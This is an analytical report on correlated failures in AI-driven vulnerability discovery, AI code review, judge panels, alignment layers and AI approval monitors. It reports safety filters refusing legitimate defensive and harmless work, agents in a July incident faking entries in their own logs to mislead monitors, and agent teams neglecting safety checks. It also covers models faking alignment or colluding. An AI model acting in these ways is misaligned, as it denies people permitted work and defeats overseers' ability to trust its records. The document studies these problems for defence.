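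Some of the backlog will never need a fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, and even the confirmed findings include flaws that maintainers already knew about or have decided not to fix. Anthropic may also have missed some fixes.

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that serious vulnerabilities took two weeks to fix on average. But maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious ones reported by then, so the average presumably leaves out the slowest cases. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

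Companies that own their code can fix vulnerabilities much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 in three weeks.

Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's figures. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy about the data" and objected that the company would not release details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes when its public ledger listed 202. He also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings. Ratings that mark nearly everything as urgent are little help to a volunteer deciding what to fix first. The exact counts are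 uncertain, but these discrepancies are too small to explain the gap between reports and fixes.

### How often searchers find the same vulnerability

A defender who searches the way an attacker does will remove more of the vulnerabilities that attacker could use, as in the earlier example with 70 shared finds. The size of this benefit depends on the rediscovery rate, which is how often a second searcher finds a vulnerability the first already knows about.

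Two estimates from 2017 put the rate of independent rediscovery fairly low. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart at RAND, an American research organisation, studied a private stockpile of more than 200 exploits, which are working methods for using a vulnerability. They estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the underlying vulnerabilities within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined public records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and estimated that 15% to 20% were found at least twice within a year. The lower figure for the secret stockpile is unsurprising, because it contains only flaws that everyone else has so far missed.

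Maintainers in 2026 describe much more overlap between security reports. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle these reports for Linux, said they had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most were now correct, and duplicates arrived every day, which he said had "never happened before". A Linux maintainer who signs himself greg (2026) saw different groups report the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix.

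Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complaining of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". According to the Linux project's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, when one researcher finds a bug this way, others often find it on the same day.

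Anthropic's reports overlap with other people's work and with each other. Garrity found 18 vulnerabilities that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. His employer, VulnCheck, describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, that the security company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell in November because many of its reports duplicated others it had made.

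These accounts do not establish a rate. The closest figure is Bagnall's estimate that maybe a third of Samba's valid security bugs appear in more than one report, but that leaves out the bugs attackers find and don't report.

Experiments can measure rediscovery directly. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten cheap models on files containing 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's AI had already found. The best model found 65 of them in four attempts. When the models also received a short briefing on each program, all ten found the same 21, and none found 11 of the others. The bugs in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) were harder to rediscover. Three models each made 18 attempts at six bugs linked to Mythos; GPT-5.5 succeeded five times, Claude Opus 4.7 once and Kimi K2 never.

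The chance that someone else will rediscover a vulnerability varies widely around the average. Almost anyone with a cheap model will find some vulnerabilities, while others may stay hidden until a better model arrives. This affects how long a finder should keep a vulnerability secret. The convention is to allow 90 days for repairs before publication. But the second finder of an easy flaw may be an attacker, and then, as a message in Stanley's discussion warned, an exploit appears while the maintainers are still keeping the flaw secret. Linux now requires people to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Secrecy still gives maintainers useful time when only an unreleased model can find the flaw.

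When AI models search for bugs, their findings overlap more with one another's than with people's. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 programs had fixed over 18 months, then had ten models search the versions from before the fixes. The best run found 20.8% of the bugs. Most of the models' other findings were real bugs that the maintainers had not fixed. Among bugs of the same type, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically overlapped 6.3 times as much with each other as with the maintainers' fixes. The study covered bugs of all kinds, not just vulnerabilities, but it suggests that a defender's AI is more likely to find the same bugs as an attacker's AI than the same bugs as a human attacker.

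### The economic case for mass discovery

RAND's 2017 work is also the basis for an economic argument that finding vulnerabilities on a large scale favours defenders. It found that exploits for secret vulnerabilities stayed useful for 6.9 years on average. RUSI, a British defence institute, cites this figure and puts the price of a browser exploit at a few hundred thousand to several million dollars.

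An exploit that costs $1 million and works for 6.9 years costs its owner about $145,000 a year. If defenders use AI to find and fix the vulnerability within six months, the same capability costs $2 million a year. One fix protects every user who installs it, while attackers have to keep paying for replacements. Some will decide the attack is no longer worth the price.

The argument assumes that exploits stay expensive, but AI may make them cheaper. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) reports a test in which a DeepSeek model found bugs in the core of Microsoft's operating system for $11 each. Turning a bug into an exploit costs more. But if a new exploit cost $50,000 in total, an attacker could replace it every six months for $100,000 a year, less than the old one cost.

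A fix also protects nobody until people install it. CSIS's *Who Pays?* explains that releasing software first and repairing it later was workable for companies because unknown vulnerabilities were fairly rare and attackers took a long time to exploit them. Neither condition is safe to assume now. Aspen Digital describes how, in June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand urged executives to act within months, not years.

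Old systems may never receive a fix. If the maker of a hospital's scanner has gone out of business, each vulnerability that researchers publish in the scanner's software helps attackers but not the hospital. Other weaknesses lie outside the code. RAND's *Tipping the Cyber Balance* (2026), which is more pessimistic than the economic argument, describes an attack through a remote login page that did not require a second proof of identity. Finding every vulnerability in the login software would not have prevented it.

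Access to the best models is also unequal. Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners. Their fixes reach far more organisations because they make widely used software, but a hospital that wrote its own booking system gets no such help. Cheap models can partly close the gap. Simecek and colleagues located 70 of the 95 vulnerabilities for $66, using 12 searches divided among three such models. But they had told the models which files to examine, and attackers can buy the same models.

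The economic argument seems strongest for software that its owner can repair and update automatically, such as a browser. It is much weaker for volunteer projects with thousands of unfixed reports and for equipment that nobody updates. Anthropic expects AI to make software far more secure eventually, but warns of new risks while people find flaws quickly and fix them slowly. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the possible shift in the balance between attackers and defenders as significant and difficult to measure.

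### Mistakes cost defenders more

An attacker can usually fail and try again. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 99.3% chance of getting in at least once in 5,000 attempts. The July attack succeeded even though most of its actions failed.

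The more changes a defender makes to a live system, the more likely it is that one of them will break something. If a firm installs 500 AI-written fixes and each has a 1% chance of breaking something, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one will. A model that is right 99% of the time would be a formidable attacker, but a firm could not safely let it install fixes without testing them. This disadvantage arises mainly when defenders install a fix, block a user or disconnect a machine, since they too can easily repeat a search.

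In July 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company had meant the update to help its software detect new attack methods. CrowdStrike's own review found that a bug in its content validator, a program that checks updates before release, had let the faulty update through. The outage happened before the current surge in flaws found by AI, so it does not show how often hurried repairs cause failures.

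False alarms also take up defenders' time, because somebody has to check them. In the Windows test, three models' reports were correct 79% to 86% of the time, compared with 47% to 60% for the other four. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for bug reports in February 2026 because of the junk they received. daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says that junk was no longer a problem after they returned to the reporting site HackerOne in March, but reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, so the maintainers did not have less work.

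Repeating a search could help maintainers decide which reports to read first. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran each scan five times. Models that found a known vulnerability usually found it every time, but only 14% of their additional reports appeared in all five scans, and about half appeared just once. That test used small programs, however. In the larger programs of *HoF-Bench*, 62% of the rediscoveries came from models that found the vulnerability in only some of their four attempts, so it would be a mistake to discard every report that appears only once.

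### When AI models refuse to help the defender

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the July attack with leading models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, through their maker's online services. This required sending large amounts of real attack commands, and the services' safety filters blocked the requests. According to a later Hugging Face report that Forlini quotes, the models "refused a large part of that work".

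The team turned to GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released about a month earlier. Anyone can download the model, so Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, where no provider could block the work. This also kept the attack data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, took the episode as a sign of how much the two countries' AI industries depend on each other, since a Chinese model had helped to defend an American company from an attack by an American model.

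The refusals became a political argument. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. Delangue told Forlini that a company under attack cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious files or might flag its account. His business is built around open models, so he has a commercial interest in this view. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own disclosure, describing its experience as "not an argument against safety measures" and advising defenders to have a suitable model tested and ready to run on their own machines before an attack.

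This was a correlated failure of availability. Hugging Face could not use the second model for work the first had refused, though neither model had overlooked the evidence. Both failed because their filters assessed the text of a request, and an investigator has to send much the same text as an attacker.

Before an attack, a defender could easily miss that a model refuses requests needed to respond to one. Suppose a hospital sends a model 10,000 requests a month, of which 50 contain attack commands, and the model's filter blocks 40 of those and 10 others. The overall refusal rate is only 0.5%, but it is 80% for the requests with attack commands, which are the ones that matter in an emergency. If a backup model has a similar filter, testing it on routine work will not reveal that it would refuse the same requests.

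Both models Forlini names are Anthropic's, so the episode does not show that every American model would have refused. Other companies have similar filters. Paina and colleagues wanted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check bug reports, but it often refused on cybersecurity grounds. They used Claude Opus 5 and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, instead, so models do not always refuse the same work, even when they come from the same company. Filters can also block harmless work. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes a refusal when he asked Claude about new settings in Git, a program that tracks changes to code.

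A government order can make several models unavailable at once. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had got round Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. A firm that used one as a backup for the other would have lost both. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that security leaders at companies including Adobe, Zoom and Sophos argued that the block hurt defenders more than attackers. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 signed an open letter asking the government to reverse it.

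There is still a good case for the safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes eight months of operations in which people tried to use Claude for cyberattacks, fraud and other harm before the company stopped them. If a filter let through anyone who claimed to be investigating an attack, attackers would make the same claim. In May, Anthropic said no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of models like Mythos, and gave this as its reason for not yet releasing them to the public.

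Sacks's argument is strongest where attackers can already download a model as good as the one being filtered. Forlini cites a report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If so, attackers lose little when those two models refuse work that GLM-5.2 will do. But the argument does not extend to stronger models, which could give attackers abilities they cannot get elsewhere. A filter is therefore more useful the further its model is ahead of those that attackers can download.

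Providers can reduce the conflict by checking who is asking. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lifts some restrictions for security professionals whose work it has verified. A defender would need to join before an attack and would still depend on the provider. Running a model on the defender's own machines avoids that dependence, but the model may be less capable and needs suitable hardware.

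### When one model writes and reviews code

Coding agents now write code faster than people can review it, so many firms have a model do the review as well. If the same model does both, it may again miss a security flaw that it did not recognise while writing. Starting a new conversation reduces the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured, but does not give the model knowledge it lacks.

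*PROBE* includes a test of one model checking its own work, although the work was a list of bugs and not a program. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote descriptions of the 2,457 bugs after reading the maintainers' changes. The researchers then had Terra audit the list with more reasoning, and checked 100 of the entries by hand without seeing its verdicts. They rejected 12 of the 100. Terra rejected only six of those 12, along with 11 entries that the researchers accepted. The sample is small and the researchers may have made mistakes too, but Paina and colleagues judged the agreement barely better than chance and kept the whole list.

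AI checkers did much better at a different task in the same study. Models from three companies judged whether reported bugs were real, and were told to demonstrate each one by making the program fail on a realistic input. Excluding cases that either side found inconclusive, they agreed with a human grader on 93% of 131 findings. Using models from different companies may have helped, but so may requiring a demonstration, because a model cannot make a program fail just by finding the bug report plausible.

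AI reviewers also seem to pay too little attention to some kinds of fault. In *PROBE*, wrong arithmetic and comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes, while failures to handle every kind of input made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. If a coding agent builds a hospital's booking form that does not allow for patients who have only one name, a reviewer with this tendency is more likely to check the date calculations than to notice the omission. The study did not compare code written by people with code written by AI, so it does not show that AI-written code has more faults of this kind.

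Adding a second model may not help much with writing fixes. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested 14 models on 56 vulnerabilities, 41 of them artificial. Only two vulnerabilities were fixed by exactly one model. The models tended to succeed on the same easy, well-known flaws and fail on most of the artificial ones. Several of the models were small and are now old, so current models may complement each other better.

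A firm can measure the problem in its own code much as Paina and colleagues did. It would take a random sample of the changes its AI reviewer approved, have a security engineer examine them without seeing the AI's comments, and count the flaws only the engineer finds. If another company's model catches most of those flaws, it is worth adding as a reviewer.

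## Adding more models and more layers of AI

A firm that gains from one extra AI reviewer might add several more and let them vote. Engineers tested the same idea in the 1980s with programs written by people.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote their own version of the same program. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could consult any books but not each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran it on a million more.

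Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 that would be expected if they failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

In a preliminary analysis, every fault that programs had in common appeared at both universities. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 180 degrees or zero, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times. Another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

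About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may remove individual slips but leave shared misconceptions. If so, careful testing improves each program but makes the remaining failures more alike.

Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating it. Knight and Leveson had limited their original conclusion to one small program and had not ruled out combining several versions. They had warned that the combination may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, and had advised engineers not to use the method where failures could endanger lives until they had more evidence.

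### The same experiment with AI agents

Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to five coding agents, which ran 23 models in total. Each model was used to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million further tests, 27 of these 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

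Voting still reduced failures. A group of three programs counted as failing only if at least two of them failed. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, across all 17,296 possible groups.

Both results hold because the programs had two kinds of fault. The published figures imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. The task there was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Almost all the other failures occurred in one program at a time, and most of them came from the worst program. Splitting the averages between the two kinds of fault shows what voting did:

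| Average failures in a million tests | One program | Three programs voting |
|---|---|---|
| From the circle mistake | 157 | 131 |
| From other faults | 230 | Almost 0 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removes a mistake that only one member of the group makes. It does little about a mistake that is common among the programs, because two of the three will often make it. If a share q of all programs makes a certain mistake, the chance that a random group of three votes for it is about:

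3q² − 2q³

For a mistake that 10% of programs make, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen programs make it is 2.8%. For the circle mistake, which 37.5% make, the chance is about 32%. If 60% of programs make a mistake, the chance rises to 65%, so a majority vote is wrong more often than a single program.

Using different programming languages did not prevent the circle mistake, which appeared in all three. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed, so choosing that supplier would have worked better than voting. But a customer could not have known this from the 200 tests, because all 48 programs had passed them.

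### How much of the benefit remains

One specification cannot show how well voting works in general. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems from programming contests. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, grouped the rest in threes and fives, and measured how much of the possible benefit voting achieved:

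effectiveness = actual gain from voting / gain expected if failures were independent

Suppose single programs solve 80% of problems, and voting would raise this to 90% if their failures were independent. If voting actually raises it to 84%, its effectiveness is 0.4. These were the results:

| Source of the programs | Three voting | Five voting |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| At least two different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
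| One model | 0.27 | 0.24 |

A single program passed every test for a problem in 88% of cases, and voting raised this only to 90% with three programs and 91% with five. Using different models helped most, and different programming languages helped a little. Changing the instructions hardly mattered, so asking one model to be unconventional is a poor substitute for asking another model.

Some pairs of models complemented each other much better than others. Groups of five programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 0.69 of the possible gain. But the highest reliability for any pair of models was 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that GPT-OSS reached alone. A buyer should therefore compare any proposed group with its best member, because weaker members can outvote a strong one.

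Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest that a problem allowed. They also had fewer causes than they seemed to. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on a grid's overall size and ignoring how its contents were arranged. Counting the patterns would have greatly overstated how diverse the programs were.

The study left out the strongest models, so the exact figures may not apply to them. Its baseline also treats all the tests of a problem as equally hard, so some of the missing benefit must come from differences in difficulty, as the Eckhardt–Lee model predicts, rather than from anything peculiar to language models.

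### Panels of AI judges

Developers can also have several AI judges vote on whether an answer is acceptable. Suppose each judge misses 20% of bad answers, and voting is as effective for judges as it was for programs in the study by Nogueira and colleagues. The panel would then miss these shares of bad answers:

| Size of panel | Independent judges | Judges from different models | Copies of one model |
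|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 17.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 13.7% | 16.6% |

A panel of five different models would miss more than twice as many bad answers as five independent judges, and would do worse than even three independent judges. These figures are only illustrative, because judging an answer differs from writing a program, and a real panel could be more or less effective. AI judges also give higher marks to models that resemble them, so similar judges may all favour the same model, and their agreement would look like stronger evidence than it is.

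A majority vote can also discard the one correct verdict. If two judges have learned an outdated tax rule and the third has learned the current one, the panel approves incorrect accounts. Knight and Leveson describe a safer arrangement, in which two programs controlled railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden. If their results differed, the signals turned red, so one correct program was enough to stop the trains.

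A firm could do the same by sending an answer to a person whenever any judge flags it. If three independent judges each miss 20% of bad answers, 0.8% of bad answers would get past all three. But if each judge also flags 5% of good answers, people would have to check about 14% of the good ones. If all three judges have learned the outdated rule, none of them will flag the answer and nobody will check the accounts.

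### Layers of different safety methods

Developers can also combine different methods instead of several models that do the same job. Engineers call this defence in depth, and it works well only if the methods rarely fail on the same cases.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether that is true of methods for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They examined seven techniques:

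- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.
- AI feedback: another model does the rating, following principles that people have written.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker supervisor.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person picks the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it.
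- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, trains a better system on the combined result, and repeats the process.

They then considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and judged which techniques each condition could defeat:

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
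|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| A model learns early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
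| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour learned in training does not carry over safely to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the three techniques that fit most easily into current practice. They share five of the seven weaknesses. Every condition that could make human feedback fail could also make the other two fail, so adding them to human feedback covers none of its gaps. They overlap so much because all three adjust a model already trained on a huge amount of text and assume that a supervisor can recognise good work more easily than produce it.

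Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because the only weakness they clearly share is the last one in the table. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them. They knew of no leading model trained with debate, so nobody could say whether the two would work together.

The table records two researchers' judgement, not test results. Their text contradicts it in places, describing iterated amplification as possibly open to deception and collusion. The table also shows only whether a weakness exists, not how serious it is. Two techniques might both count as vulnerable to a model that fakes good behaviour, even if one catches it nine times out of ten. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and testing, which they expect to be useful extra layers because both work so differently. The analysis is most useful as a warning against counting layers, since a developer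 that lists three safety methods may in effect have little more than one.

### Safety research done by AI

Some developers hope that AI agents will take over much of the research on making AI safe, with each generation of agents helping to judge whether the next is safe to release. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from May 2026, argues that this could produce a confident but wrong verdict even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The argument starts from the fact that researchers cannot directly measure whether a very capable model is safe. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much it proves.

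The problem gets worse when AI agents combine the results of many studies. Suppose agents produce ten studies that all suggest a new model is safe, and each study has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false in a way that invalidates them, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. The overall verdict can therefore be far too confident even if no study contains a careless mistake.

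Shared errors are likely to be a bigger problem among AI agents than among human researchers. Humans also share mistaken assumptions, such as the widespread belief among nineteenth-century physicists that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. But agents may share weights, training methods and data, so their errors probably overlap more than those of separate human teams. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. And they can produce far more studies than people have time to read properly.

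In other sciences, later experiments usually expose such errors, but here the error might become apparent only after the developer has released a dangerous model.

Chen and colleagues have a partial answer. Their agents reduced ten known kinds of failure, and tests chosen in advance were used to judge whether each repair worked, so the agents did not need to persuade a human reviewer. This is a good reason to trust agents more with well-defined repairs than with open-ended judgements. But the tests may not measure the right thing, and if all ten repairs depended on tests with the same flaw, ten good results would be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

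The claim that AI research is more correlated than human research is plausible, given how often models make the same mistakes on test questions. But nobody has yet measured the difference for research. Researchers could start by giving agents the early notes from finished projects that are too recent to be in their training data. They could then check whether different agents reach the same wrong conclusions, and whether human teams do so less often.

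### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A model working in a team can also miss a problem that it would have caught alone. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found across 12 tasks that teams of agents were better than single agents at reaching business goals but behaved worse. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

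In their main experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could meet both requirements on the patients in the test, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In some runs, one agent did all the work. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model.

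With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 points or less for two other Claude models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other four models. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from the same team's results on a different task.

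Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Teams ran the complete program on real data less often than single agents, so they noticed fewer harmful results. When they did notice one, they were less likely to try to fix it. Accounting for these differences reduced the single agent's average advantage on the sepsis task from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

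Adding reviewers did not reliably solve the problem. The researchers tried giving each coding agent its own reviewer, having the coding agents review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Even telling every coding agent it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap on that task.

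In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out what safety required of the whole system and made one coding agent the safety lead, with the power to change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team, more than the single agent's advantage. On the news task, it worked for most models but left teams of Opus 4.6 agents 8 points behind.

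The document and the safety lead seem to work in different ways. Naming a lead made teams test more and fix more of the problems they found. The document alone did not increase testing, and probably just made the agents more cautious. When safety and cost conflict, extra caution raises both the safety score and the cost, so part of the improvement comes from giving safety more weight rather than from better checking.

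All the agents were Claude models, and another Claude model read the records to decide which of them had tested, noticed or fixed what. It had to support each finding with a quotation, but could still have missed lapses. The main comparison does not depend on these findings, because the researchers measured the programs' results on the test patients directly.

This kind of failure needs a different remedy from a shared blind spot. Agents using the same model checked the program more often when they worked alone, so a lack of knowledge does not explain why the teams missed so much. If a hospital has one AI reviewer for its appointment software and another for its pharmacy software, each might approve its own part while neither tests whether a patient admitted at night receives the right medicine. Putting one agent in charge of the whole system could fix that without a new model. But if the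 model has learned the wrong dose, an agent in charge that uses the same model will probably approve it too.

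## Checks that use different evidence or are not AI models

Suppose a fraudster emails a firm an invoice that seems to come from a regular supplier but gives the fraudster's bank account. Three AI reviewers from three companies read it, find nothing wrong and approve the payment. All three may have reasoned well and still missed the fraud, because nothing in the invoice reveals that the account number is false. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) uses the phrase "one monitor counted three times" for three judges that read one document.

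Accountants dealt with this problem long before AI. In a three-way match, a firm pays an invoice only if it agrees with both the purchase order and the record of goods received. The firm also keeps its own list of suppliers' bank details, confirms any change independently, and requires different people to request and approve a payment. A cheap model that compares the account number on the invoice with the firm's list would catch the forgery that three strong models missed.

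Designers of AI monitoring seldom apply this principle. In all but one of the designs that Zanolini reviewed, no monitor had evidence that the others lacked. Usually they all read the same full record of an agent's actions. But some agents in the July incident faked entries in their own records, which could have misled any number of models reading them. A log on a machine that the agents could not reach would have contained the real commands.

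### Listing which checkers can fail together

Researchers in distributed computing study how a group of computers can reach a correct decision when some of them fail. *DAG-based Consensus with Asymmetric Trust* (2025) describes an approach that Malkhi and Reiter introduced, which starts from a list of fail-prone sets. Each set contains computers that might all fail at the same time.

The same method works for invoices. Suppose three models read the invoice, a fourth checker consults the supplier list and a fifth consults the delivery receipt. The fail-prone sets are:

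- the three invoice readers, which a forged invoice could mislead together
- the supplier-list checker, which would be wrong if the list were wrong
- the delivery checker, which would be wrong if the receipt were wrong.

The firm should pay only if the approving checkers do not all belong to one fail-prone set. At least one approving checker must then be right, provided the list of sets is complete and only one set fails at a time. Approval from one invoice reader and the supplier-list checker is enough, but approval from only the three invoice readers is not, even though they are a majority of the five checkers.

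A good rule must also let genuine payments through when some checkers wrongly object, which is possible if no two fail-prone sets together include every checker. Without the delivery checker, the other two sets would include every checker. If the invoice readers then approved a payment and the supplier-list checker objected, the firm could not tell which side was wrong, so any rule would sometimes pay a fraudster or refuse a genuine supplier.

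Zanolini also describes a case in which no vote count works. Three models each check three records separately, which makes nine checkers. Suppose the invoice is misleading, and model X has a flaw that makes it wrong about this payment whatever it reads:

| | Invoice | Supplier list | Delivery receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Model Y | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Model Z | Wrong | Right | Right |

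A fraudulent payment would get five approvals and a genuine one only four, so no minimum number of votes separates them. The firm can instead define a fail-prone set for each combination of one model and one record, containing every checker that uses either, and disregard approvals that all come from a single set. The five wrong checkers all use model X or the invoice, so they fit into one set. The four right checkers use two models and two records between them, so no single set contains all four.

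The condition is stricter if a dishonest requester can show different checkers different versions of the same payment. In that case, no three fail-prone sets may together include every checker. *Symmetry all the way down* (2026) explains that this generalises the familiar rule that a group in which any f members might fail needs more than 3f members.

Zanolini tested rules for approving payments using twelve small language models. Counting sources instead of votes blocked fewer genuine payments and was equally safe, but no rule that relied only on the models withstood every attack. Adding a short program that compares two account numbers helps because wording cannot change its result.

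The method depends on the list being accurate. If a clerk updated the supplier list from the fraudster's email, the list and the invoice would agree and both would be wrong. Separate records also wouldn't help if an intruder used a manager's account to order goods that nobody needed, because every document would match. Some questions, such as whether a letter to a customer is misleading, can't be checked against a second record. A signed provenance record, where one exists, can serve as another source.

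### Tests and who writes them

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend guarding AI with simpler systems, some of them built and verified by conventional methods. They accept that this is often difficult. A program that stops a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles needs their positions, and it usually depends on AI to find them. If the car and its guard use similar vision models, both may miss the same cyclist.

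Software is easier to check this way because people can test it. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. A persuasive comment in the code cannot change the result. But somebody has to choose the inputs and expected answers, and errors can become correlated again then. A model that has learned last year's tax allowance may put the outdated figure in both the program and the test, so the program will pass.

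Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models write programs for tasks from three standard collections and kept one faulty program per task, the one whose fault was hardest to expose. The models then wrote tests, either in the same conversation in which they had apparently written the faulty program or while seeing only the task description. The tests caught 14% of the faults in the first arrangement and 25% in the second. Since every program was faulty, the conditional miss rates were 86% and 75%.

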